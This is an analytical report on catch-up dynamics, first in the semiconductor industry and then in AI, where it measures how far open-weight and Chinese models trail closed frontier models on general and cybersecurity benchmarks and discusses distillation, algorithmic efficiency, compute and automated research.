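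TSMC began volume production of its 7-nanometre process in 2018. Engineers generally regarded it as a close equivalent of Intel's 10-nanometre process, although the names, which each company chooses for itself, suggest that TSMC was a full step ahead. Pirzada used this point in *About Intel's 10nm Process Lead* to argue that Intel was still in front. That argument depended on Intel reaching volume production, which it had not yet done.

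On its original schedule, Intel would have been about two years ahead of TSMC. Instead it was about a year behind. Intel's three-year delay accounts for the whole change, so TSMC did not have to speed up to pass it. TSMC did have to keep advancing, at a cost few companies could afford. Large orders from chip designers and long experience with older processes helped, and TSMC could buy tools from the same equipment makers as Intel.

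Intel did not recover in the next generation. In July 2020 it announced that its 7-nanometre process was 12 months behind schedule and that it might use a competitor's factories, as Fortune (2020) reported. Its shares fell 10% in after-hours trading.

### Samsung loses high-bandwidth memory and chases SK hynix

High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of stacked DRAM chips placed close to an AI processor so that data can move quickly between the memory and the processor. Samsung had been the largest DRAM maker for three decades, but SK hynix, its smaller Korean rival, became the main supplier of HBM to the chip designer Nvidia. Samsung struggled to get its HBM3E chips, the previous generation of HBM, through Nvidia's tests.

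In the second quarter of 2025, SK hynix had 64% of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) revenue and Samsung had 15%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (Park, 2026). Samsung's share rose to 23% in the next quarter and stayed between 21% and 23% until the second quarter of 2026, when it jumped to 33% and SK hynix's fell to 50%.

The jump came with a new generation, HBM4, which Samsung began shipping in February 2026. Its competitors built their first HBM4 from the same type of DRAM as before, while Samsung used a newer one. The newer type offered better speed and power efficiency but risked lower yields, because Samsung had little experience making it in volume. Samsung also made the bottom layer of the stack, which connects the memory to the processor, in its own foundry. Park reports a speed of 11.7 gigabits per second, 22% above the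 maximum for HBM3E.

Meanwhile, problems with data signals had delayed customers' approval of SK hynix's HBM4, according to the research firm TrendForce, cited by Kwon (2026) in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Full production slipped to the third quarter, and the company moved some of its capacity to ordinary memory.

Analysts disagree about whether Samsung has caught up with SK hynix in HBM. On its July earnings call, Samsung forecast that its HBM4 sales would more than triple in the third quarter and that its share of HBM would rise to about its share of all DRAM (Chen 2026, *Samsung sees tripled HBM4 sales in 3Q26*). In October, the investment bank Bernstein estimated from regional export statistics that Samsung had passed SK hynix in the third quarter, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. In November, Counterpoint was still predicting that Samsung would regain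 first place in 2027 (Park 2026, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*).

Revenue also overstates how much the technical positions have changed. SK hynix's total DRAM revenue grew by more than 40% in the third quarter, so the capacity it moved out of HBM was hardly wasted. A delay to Nvidia's next processor, which uses HBM4, can also change both companies' sales without either falling behind technically. Still, Samsung can afford a long contest. Its chip business made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won in the third quarter, of the company's 107.4 trillion total, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026).

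### Followers that failed

The Japanese companies that lost to Samsung had deep experience, and several had led the world. NEC and Hitachi merged their DRAM businesses in 2000 to form Elpida, which took over Mitsubishi's memory business in 2003. Elpida went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron bought it the following year.

From 1993 to 2000, Samsung invested an average of $1.13 billion a year in DRAM, 4.7 times the average for the four largest Japanese producers. VLSI Research (2012) traces the Japanese firms' weakness partly to bonds they had issued to pay for expansion in the early 1980s. The bonds came due in the early 1990s, when profits were poor and Japanese banks were in crisis. The yen had also risen from an average of 245 to the dollar in 1975–1985 to 119 in 1990–1995, which roughly doubled the dollar cost of anything a company paid for in yen. Japanese firms had won the lead by investing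 through a downturn, but they could no longer afford to do so.

Samsung's rivals also had to chase a company that kept improving the chips it already sold. Japanese firms that were late with the first version of the 64M chip hoped to use the second version to catch up. Samsung reached the second version first, and its version raised productivity by 40%.

GlobalFoundries gave up sooner, abandoning its 7-nanometre process in 2018 and continuing to make older kinds of chips. Pirzada describes analysts who placed Intel behind TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries because all three planned to introduce 7-nanometre processes in the second half of that year. Anyone counting Intel's rivals a few months earlier would have included GlobalFoundries, which was about to drop out.

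Estimates of catch-up time rarely include followers that never caught up, because they have no catch-up time to record. Suppose ten followers each start four years behind. Three catch up, after five, eight and eleven years, and the other seven quit after six. A study of only the successes would report an average of eight years. The seven that quit would have needed more than six years, but their records don't show how much more. Leaving them out makes followers look faster and more dangerous than most of them are.

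The same selection distorts explanations of why followers succeed. Hyundai entered memory chips in the same year as Samsung and used much the same methods. It had a laboratory in Silicon Valley, designs licensed from an American company, and a rich parent group to cover its losses. But it started with a different type of memory that was harder to make, and when it switched to DRAM, yields on its licensed 256K design stayed below 30%. Goldstar, the third Korean entrant, didn't commit to DRAM until 1989. Someone who studied only Samsung might credit its success to licences and a parent group willing to cover losses, but Hyundai had both.

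Shin similarly argues that older theories of catch-up can't explain why latecomers fail, because economists based those theories on latecomers that succeeded. He calls success "more an exception than a rule" because he found only two changes of leadership in more than five decades of the semiconductor industry.

Failed chipmakers can also recover. Hyundai's chip business merged with Goldstar's, went through a financial crisis and became SK hynix. Shin's interviews suggest that a senior Samsung engineer who joined the company in 2001 was crucial to its recovery because he brought Samsung's production system. SK hynix later became the leader in HBM, but a study that ended in 2001 would probably have counted it as a failure.

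A leader loses its position as soon as one follower catches up, so the speed of the fastest follower matters to it, rather than that of the typical one. If ten followers each have an independent one-in-ten chance of catching up within a decade, the leader has about a 65% chance of losing its lead in that time. In practice the chances are linked, since a price collapse can ruin several followers at once and a mistake by the leader helps them all. The fast successes are therefore the right cases for a leader to study when deciding how long it can safely wait, as long as it does not expect every follower to match them.

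### How long catching up takes and when the lead changes hands

Four successes are too few for a useful average, and the time each took depends heavily on which year is counted as the start. The Japanese firms matched the Americans three years after the VLSI Project began, but Japan's government had been running computer and chip projects since 1962. Samsung took eight years to go from its first 64K chip to leading mass production of the 16M, but it had entered the chip business nine years before that first chip. In both cases, the follower spent a decade or more building skills before it closed the final gap quickly. TSMC, and Samsung in HBM, caught up fastest, but both were already among the best in the world and their rivals had run into trouble.

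Samsung's technical lag shrank fairly steadily in the 1980s, but sales leadership changed abruptly. Hitachi sold the most 64K chips in 1981, and Toshiba, which had been somewhat behind, took the lead in the 1M generation, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Toshiba's Victory in Breaking "1M bit DRAM Wall"*. Shin found that until 1993 the lead passed to a new company with each new generation of memory. TSMC also passed Intel during a change of generation, and Samsung's share of HBM barely moved for three quarters before HBM4 arrived.

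A new generation of chips gives followers a chance to catch up because little of the leader's experience carries over, at least in memory chips. Every chipmaker also has to choose new methods and equipment, and the leader may choose badly. A follower's lag can therefore look stable for a year or more and then vanish.

But a leader that prepares well can use the same moment to extend its lead. When the industry moved from eight-inch to twelve-inch wafers, Samsung had pilot lines running in early 1997, two to four years before its competitors. It also worked on three generations of DRAM at once. Memory chips had to meet about ten technical standards in the early 1990s, but one later type had to meet about 330. The leader had the most influence over these standards and knew earliest what they would require. Shin gives these as some of the reasons nobody overtook Samsung in memory as a whole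 for the next two decades.

These times also differ from catch-up time as defined earlier, which assumes that the leader stops. The Japanese leaders kept advancing while Samsung chased them. Between late 1983 and early 1988, Samsung cut its lag from about four years to six months, so in four and a quarter years it covered ground that had taken the leaders about seven and three-quarters. At that pace, it would have needed a little over two years to close a four-year lag behind leaders who had stopped. The estimate is crude, since the early lags are uncertain and Samsung's progress slowed as it got closer. From 1988, closing the last six months took about three more years.

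Intel brought no new process into volume production between 2014 and 2019, and TSMC passed it in 2018, about four years into that gap. This is the closest that any leader in this record came to stopping, though Intel kept improving its 14-nanometre chips and spent heavily to get the next process working.

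## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

AI models have no shared milestone comparable to a chipmaker's first working chip, so researchers use test scores to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. They take an open-weight model's score and calculate how much earlier a closed model first scored as high.

Raschka measured how far Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the frontier. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on a progress index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, so the lag at release was 64 days. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no developer had released a stronger open-weight model in the meantime.

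A lag measured this way grows by a day every day and falls only when someone publishes a better open-weight model. Suppose a new open-weight model comes out every 90 days, and each is 60 days behind the frontier at release. The lag then ranges from 60 to 150 days and averages 105. A list of release-day lags would include only the 60-day figure, making open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are on average.

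### Why the estimates differ

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI used it to estimate that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months.

Both estimates count an open-weight model as level with an earlier closed one if the difference between their scores could be noise. For the 2026 figure, Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as caught up if the model came out ahead in at least 5% of those recalculations. Requiring the open-weight model's main score to be higher than the closed model's would have raised the lag from four months to six. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, about two points below what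 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. The uncertainty around each score is several points wide, so Kimi counts as caught up under the 5% rule but would not under the stricter one.

The choice of test can matter even more. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind on Artificial Analysis's main index when it came out in April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model on hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It performed like a closed model five months older on short exercises and worse than one seven months older in a long simulated attack. The US Commerce Department analysis mentioned earlier put the model about eight months behind.

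### Public tests, private tests and uneven abilities

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. It divided each test into score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. For each threshold, it measured the time from when a closed model first crossed it to when an open-weight model did. It left out thresholds that no open-weight model had crossed yet, so the longest lags may be missing from the data.

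Developers can raise a model's score on a public test by training it on very similar tasks. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers may do this more aggressively than closed ones, which would explain why open-weight models do worse on private tests. If so, public tests understate how far these models trail the frontier.

Private tests have faults that can make the gap look larger than it is. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies, where a poor setup can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. Closed developers may also have seen some of the private material. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and the questions in another private test had passed through developers' own systems. The 8-to-10-month figure could therefore be somewhat high. It is still probably the better guide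 to work that nobody has turned into a test, because developers have had less chance to prepare for such work.

Missing test results can also distort the measured lag. Epoch AI warned in October 2025 that the latest gap probably looked larger than it was, because some recent open-weight models did not yet have enough results to receive a score.

A single figure for the lag also averages over very different abilities. Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, using data from the evaluation group METR. METR measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete in half of its attempts.

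Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on the coding, research and office tests they had chosen, yet they still preferred Fable for daily work. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and largely to the limits of benchmarks. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) raises the possibility that closed developers also gain an advantage by training directly on feedback from their users. Tests with fixed questions could easily miss that kind of improvement.

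### The lag in cybersecurity

Open-weight models mostly trail by longer on tests of hacking skill than on the general indexes. AISI gave models 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both four months older.

AISI also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps, then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI considers this result weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer simulated networks to test on.

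Other estimates fall in or near the same range. The Decoder reported that a Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks put open models 5.7 months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

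A comparison with Claude Mythos Preview gives a shorter lag. Anthropic announced that model in April 2026 as the first that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Writing for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can do this too. Lambert's timeline in *Open Language Models* (2026) dates GLM-5.3 to August, about four months later. Some experts had guessed that other developers would need six months.

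A model can do the same kind of thing as another without matching its score, so GLM-5.3 may still be weaker at hacking. The two estimates might also differ only because they count back from different dates. If Barry counted back from October, when the estimate appeared, six to seven months earlier would be March or April, close to the Mythos announcement.

These comparisons mostly give each model the same amount of computation, but the older closed models cost more to run. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.28, at advertised prices. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore let the DeepSeek model try about 45 times as often. Extra computation can help a lot. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle three-hour tasks with a limit of two million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and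 ten-hour tasks with a limit of ten million. The lag may therefore be shorter for someone with little money than it appears in these tests.

### Whether the gap is narrowing

Open-weight models started far behind. Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, scored 39.9 on a set of tests where OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, according to Cloutier and colleagues. By Epoch AI's count, the first open-weight model to match GPT-4 was DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. Two months later, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B briefly closed the gap by matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model on Epoch AI's index. The gap reopened in September, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

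Estimates of the gap over the next few months differ widely between indexes. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds its widest gap in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 matched only Claude 3 Opus, a model 9.8 months older. Cloutier and colleagues match DeepSeek V3 with GPT-4o, which was about seven months old. Epoch AI's scores from October 2025 put DeepSeek V3 only about three and a half months behind. The 9.8-month estimate comes from scoring every model on hard tests from 2026. Early models all score low on these tests, so small differences can change which ones count as equal. This may explain much of the estimated gap.

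In January 2025, a month after V3, DeepSeek released R1, its first major reasoning model. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around that release and has grown since. A trend line for the gap can therefore slope downwards if it starts in December 2024 but upwards if it starts in January 2025.

| Measure | Earlier lag | Later lag | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, on release day | 71 days, July 2024 | 64 days, November 2026 | Nearly flat |
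| Raschka, on release day | 130 days, January 2025 | 64 days, November 2026 | Halved |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, on release day | 9.8 months, December 2024 | 3.4 months, June 2026 | Narrower |
| Epoch AI, averages | 3.5 months, 2023 to October 2025 | 4 months, January to May 2026 | Slightly wider |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Smallest around January 2025 | 4–6 months (public) or 8–10 (private), 2026 | Wider |
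| AISI, hacking | 6–10 months, most of 2025 | 4–7 months, mid-2026 | Narrower |

The widening Epoch AI found is too small to establish a trend. Four months lies well inside the earlier estimate's interval, and the method also changed, from averaging the lag over capability levels to averaging it over days.

Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest claim that the gap is narrowing. They divide language models into three eras, each with its own tests, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. It took 8.5 months in the reasoning era. In the current era of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They conclude that the time halves with each era, which would make it about 17 months in the first.

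Three eras is a small sample, and the last result depends on which model is the starting point. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the paper's own tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass it. Counting from GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell by less than a third. The paper's measure also allows for the gap to reopen, because each era begins with a leader jumping ahead. A follower that catches up with the first model of an era may still trail the latest one, and the next jump could put it further back.

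That makes it risky to extrapolate from a shrinking gap. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* examined the gap on the Artificial Analysis index and predicted the date it would close. On that date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. A similar forecast could be made from Mozilla's data, which show that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, but Mozilla also describes a gap that resets with every release cycle.

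A lag measured in months can shrink just because the leaders speed up. On Epoch AI's index, the best closed score rose from 154.2 in December 2025 to 159.4 in April 2026, or about 1.2 points a month. At that pace, the average gap of 8 points equaled nearly seven months of progress. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, so the pace since April had been about 2.2 points a month. At the faster pace, a follower still 8 points behind would trail by less than four months, even though it had closed none of the gap in ability. These figures are rough because Epoch AI's scores for older models shift as new results come in.

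The lag clearly fell between 2023 and mid-2024. Since then, the evidence on general ability has been mixed, and the differences between tests are larger than most of the changes over time. The evidence that the lag has shrunk recently is stronger in cybersecurity, where AISI ran its own tests in both periods. But its latest test compared open-weight models only with closed models from February 2026 and earlier. AISI warns that the result does not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

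### Release dates and unreleased models

Most published lags are measured from a closed model's public release, which can come long after its developer finished training it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. For Mythos, they assume that training ended in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Anthropic released Fable 5.

How far GLM-5.3 trailed in hacking depends heavily on the starting date. It came out about two months after Fable 5 brought a Mythos-level model to the public, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and six months after Mythos Preview is assumed to have finished training. Z.ai must also have finished GLM-5.3 some time before releasing it. If it finished a month before release, the two companies completed their models five months apart.

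A leader that holds a model back for safety work will therefore seem to have a smaller lead than one that releases immediately, even if both are equally far ahead internally. Open-weight models may only seem to be catching up faster because the leaders now spend longer on testing. Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays are not new, and GPT-4's was longer than the one they assume for Mythos. Two models are too few to establish how the typical delay has changed, but these two give no sign that it has grown.

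Closed developers also sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, as Epoch AI notes, and Raschka adds that they may have privately reached past scores earlier than their public releases show. If a leader's best internal model is three months ahead of its best public one, its real lead is three months longer than the published lag, unless the follower is also holding back a stronger model. Outsiders have no good way to measure how far ahead either side's unreleased models are.

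### Open-weight developers, Chinese developers and closed rivals

Chinese developers and open-weight developers have recently trailed the frontier by nearly the same amount, because Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models. In Epoch AI's data for spring 2026, the leading Chinese model was the open-weight Kimi K2.6, and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored slightly lower. For the period since July 2024, the analysis of 17 benchmarks gives almost the same results for Chinese open-weight models alone as for all open-weight models. Before that, Chinese models trailed by more, and Meta's Llama models were the best open-weight models.

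Open-weight models would fall further behind the frontier than Chinese models if Chinese companies stopped releasing the weights of their best models. If Moonshot had not released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese lag on Raschka's index would have been about the same, but the open-weight lag would have been longer. On the same index, American open-weight developers already trail Chinese ones by about three months.

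The second-placed closed company is usually much closer to the frontier than open-weight models are. On Epoch AI's index, Google took the lead with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026 and lost it to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro two weeks later. In April, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reached about the level Google had reached eight weeks before. By late May, Google was in second place, 12 weeks behind OpenAI. The runner-up's lag ranged from almost nothing to about three months during a period when open-weight models trailed by an average of four to six months. The uncertainty ranges of the three companies' scores overlap, so their order is uncertain.

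## What lets AI followers catch up

Followers have stayed within months of the frontier despite having fewer chips and less money than the leaders. Some of their progress comes from their own research, and the rest comes from published papers, conversations between engineers, the outputs of the leaders' models, and chips and training methods that do more per dollar every year. Numerical estimates exist for only some of these channels.

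### Papers, hiring and talk

Cloutier and colleagues describe how an advance usually spreads. A leading company jumps ahead by training an impressive model with a new idea, and other developers then work out what it did and repeat it. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, but hints of the approach had appeared earlier. OpenAI had published a paper on rewarding each step of a solution and had hired Noam Brown, known for poker-playing programs. By mid-2024, every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more time to compute an answer.

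DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1-preview. On Cloutier and colleagues' tests, R1 started 12.1 points behind, whereas Llama 2 had started 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo. The idea behind o1-preview therefore reached one follower within four months of its release, though DeepSeek may have begun work earlier, from the published research.

Evidence on how staff spread technical knowledge between companies is mostly anecdotal. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, writes that people in Silicon Valley accept that engineers discuss their employers' latest technical secrets with friends. Chinese companies build on one another's methods more openly, and Lambert thinks this lets good ideas spread faster among them. Engineers who change employers presumably transfer more knowledge than those who only talk with friends, but Lambert gives no figures for either.

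Leading AI developers behave as if leaks matter. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

### Distillation

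In the simplest form of distillation, a developer collects many questions, records a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to answer the same way. The new model learns from worked examples that would otherwise take experts or a lot of computation to produce. The developer does not get the stronger model's weights or learn its rival's training methods.

Anthropic's *2028*, a May 2026 policy paper, accuses Chinese laboratories of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. It cites a former ByteDance researcher, who said that Chinese laboratories use distillation to avoid investing in their own data. Anthropic added in a July statement that distillation needs much less computation than training from scratch. According to Anthropic, distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but cannot make them equal or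 better.

Anthropic does not say how many of those months come from distillation, but it estimates that the American lead, now at least several months, could grow to 12 to 24 months if the United States stopped both distillation and Chinese access to restricted chips. If the present lead is six months, stopping both could add 6 to 18 months. The forecast comes from a company that wants both policies and competes with the laboratories it accuses. The paper also gives no figures for individual companies, so outsiders cannot check how much distilling Claude contributed to any one model.

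Lambert agrees that constant distillation probably explains a large part of how open-weight developers keep up, but he expects it to matter less over time. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The model learns from its own attempts, so another model's answers are less useful. But a strong model could still help a follower write the tasks or grade the attempts.

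In July, after reports that American officials might ban companies from using Chinese open-weight models, other critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated one and that its concern was industrial-scale distillation, whether or not the resulting models were open.

### Better algorithms and the training bill

A follower that arrives later can also train the same model for less. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. In other words, a developer needs about a sixth as much computation to reach the same capability one year later. If a leader's training run costs $1 billion, matching it after t months costs

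$1 billion × 6^(−t/12)

The middle column uses this estimate, and the other two show how much the answer depends on it.

| Months after the leader's run | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 3 | $760 million | $640 million | $560 million |
| 6 | $580 million | $410 million | $320 million |
| 12 | $330 million | $170 million | $100 million |

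These figures cover only the final training run, not failed runs, experiments, data or salaries, and they assume the price of computation stays constant. If a dollar bought 30% more computation each year, the twelve-month cost would fall from $170 million to about $130 million, so most of the saving comes from algorithms.

The calculation also assumes that the follower learns of every improvement immediately. If secrecy delayed this by six months, every saving would also come six months later. Matching the leader would then cost the follower about $2.4 billion on the first day, $1 billion after six months, and $410 million after twelve.

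Some of the leaders' methods seem to be secret. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

A follower with few chips may also gain less from an improvement it knows about. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an example with made-up numbers, the same technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but quadruples the efficiency of a run 100,000 times larger. A follower that has only enough chips for smaller runs would save less than the table shows.

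Vladimir Nesov gives a more recent but much rougher figure in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the discussion site LessWrong. Nesov guesses that methods available only in 2026, after Anthropic pretrained Fable 5, cut the computation needed by about a factor of three. If those methods arrived over about ten months, the reduction is a little under fourfold a year. The guess concerns only a few models, so it is weak grounds for replacing the sixfold estimate.

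### What a computing advantage is worth

According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 operations.

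Many companies could carry out a training run of 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 25,000 of them would finish the run in just under four months. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $140 million. That figure may not hold for every model, though. Nesov points out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more operations.

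Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic had argued in its paper *2028* that a company with more computing power can run more experiments and so find more algorithmic improvements. Anthropic also wrote in the paper that most past gains in AI performance had come from using more computation. Kaplan gives much more weight to algorithms, at least for recent years.

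If Kaplan is right, a follower with fewer chips can still train a strong model once it knows how. The leader's extra chips help it discover the methods first, but that advantage lasts only as long as it can keep the methods secret.

The sixfold estimate can be used to roughly convert a shortage of chips into time. *2028* cites a study that found that, with tighter restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. A developer with an eleventh of the computation for its training run would need about 16 months of algorithmic progress to compensate (log 11 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.34 years). Chinese models trail by about half that time or less.

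Chinese companies can catch up partly because they do not yet face the full chip shortage. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which the export rules allow because they cover chip sales but not remote use. A company can also put a large share of its chips into a single training run. Lambert, who had expected the leaders' resources to open a wider gap, suggests that performance may rise only with the logarithm of computation, so that each tenfold increase yields roughly the same improvement.

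### The follower's own research

No AI leader has stopped for long enough to show how much progress a follower would make through its own research. AI Futures Project estimates that China is about six months behind the United States and would take a year to catch up if the United States halted. These untested estimates imply that Chinese progress would slow by half on average during the halt.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the share is substantial. Anthropic has no commercial reason to flatter Chinese laboratories, yet it describes their staff as world-class and innovative and blames their lag on a lack of chips. Because Chinese laboratories share methods, each could also keep learning from the others during an American halt.

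Some diffusion would also continue after a halt. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that a company that stops training stronger models may keep finding better algorithms. Those unused discoveries could then leak or be stolen, which would speed up followers.

### How a leader could pull away

AI that helps with AI research could instead help the leader stay ahead. A leader can use its best model to build the next one before anyone outside has access. If better models speed up research by enough, each new model will take less time to build than the last.

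At present the effect looks modest. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times a few months later. If the leader works at 1.6 times the normal speed and a follower at 1.4, the leader gains the equivalent of 2.4 months of ordinary work each year, which diffusion could easily cancel. At five and three times the normal speed, the leader would gain two years of ordinary work each year. Both figures probably overstate the gain, because engineers who write code faster still have to wait for experiments to run. Followers can also use the leaders' public models for their own research, and Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing so.

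Recent evidence of acceleration comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure its prediction errors as a loss, where lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. METR puts the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

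METR did not find a matching break in Epoch AI's capability index or in its own. One explanation METR offers is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which can raise test scores with little change in the loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's older models show how much pretraining loss leaves out. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

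| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The faster fall in loss may also have a cause other than automated research. *gw's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong thread, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. A company can do that only once. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI concedes its test sample is small.

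Capabilities progress has sped up too, but over a longer period. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. The two jumps look much alike, and the first came before AI agents were much use, so anyone who attributes the second to automated research has to explain the similarity. Large-scale reinforcement learning, which the two companies adopted at different times, could account for both.

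If reinforcement learning is the main cause, followers can adopt it too. OpenAI's data cannot show whether followers are falling behind, because it doesn't include their losses. Developers also measure loss on different text, so their results aren't directly comparable.

Anthropic's researchers can work with a stronger model than the company has released, an advantage followers cannot yet copy because they can neither use that model nor distill it. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the strongest public model. Anthropic's public models had gained 9.5 points since June, so the gap is about three and a half months of progress at that pace.

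### Which chip findings carry over

Chipmakers learned about as much from foreign rivals' output as from domestic rivals' output. AI followers in China also learn from American companies, so the finding seems to apply to AI, although the amount they learn may differ. A memory maker learned about a third as much from a rival's chip as from its own, and nobody has a comparable figure for AI. Followers can probably learn more from a finished product in AI, because a model's answers are useful training material. A competitor could photograph a chip without discovering which adjustments had raised the yield.

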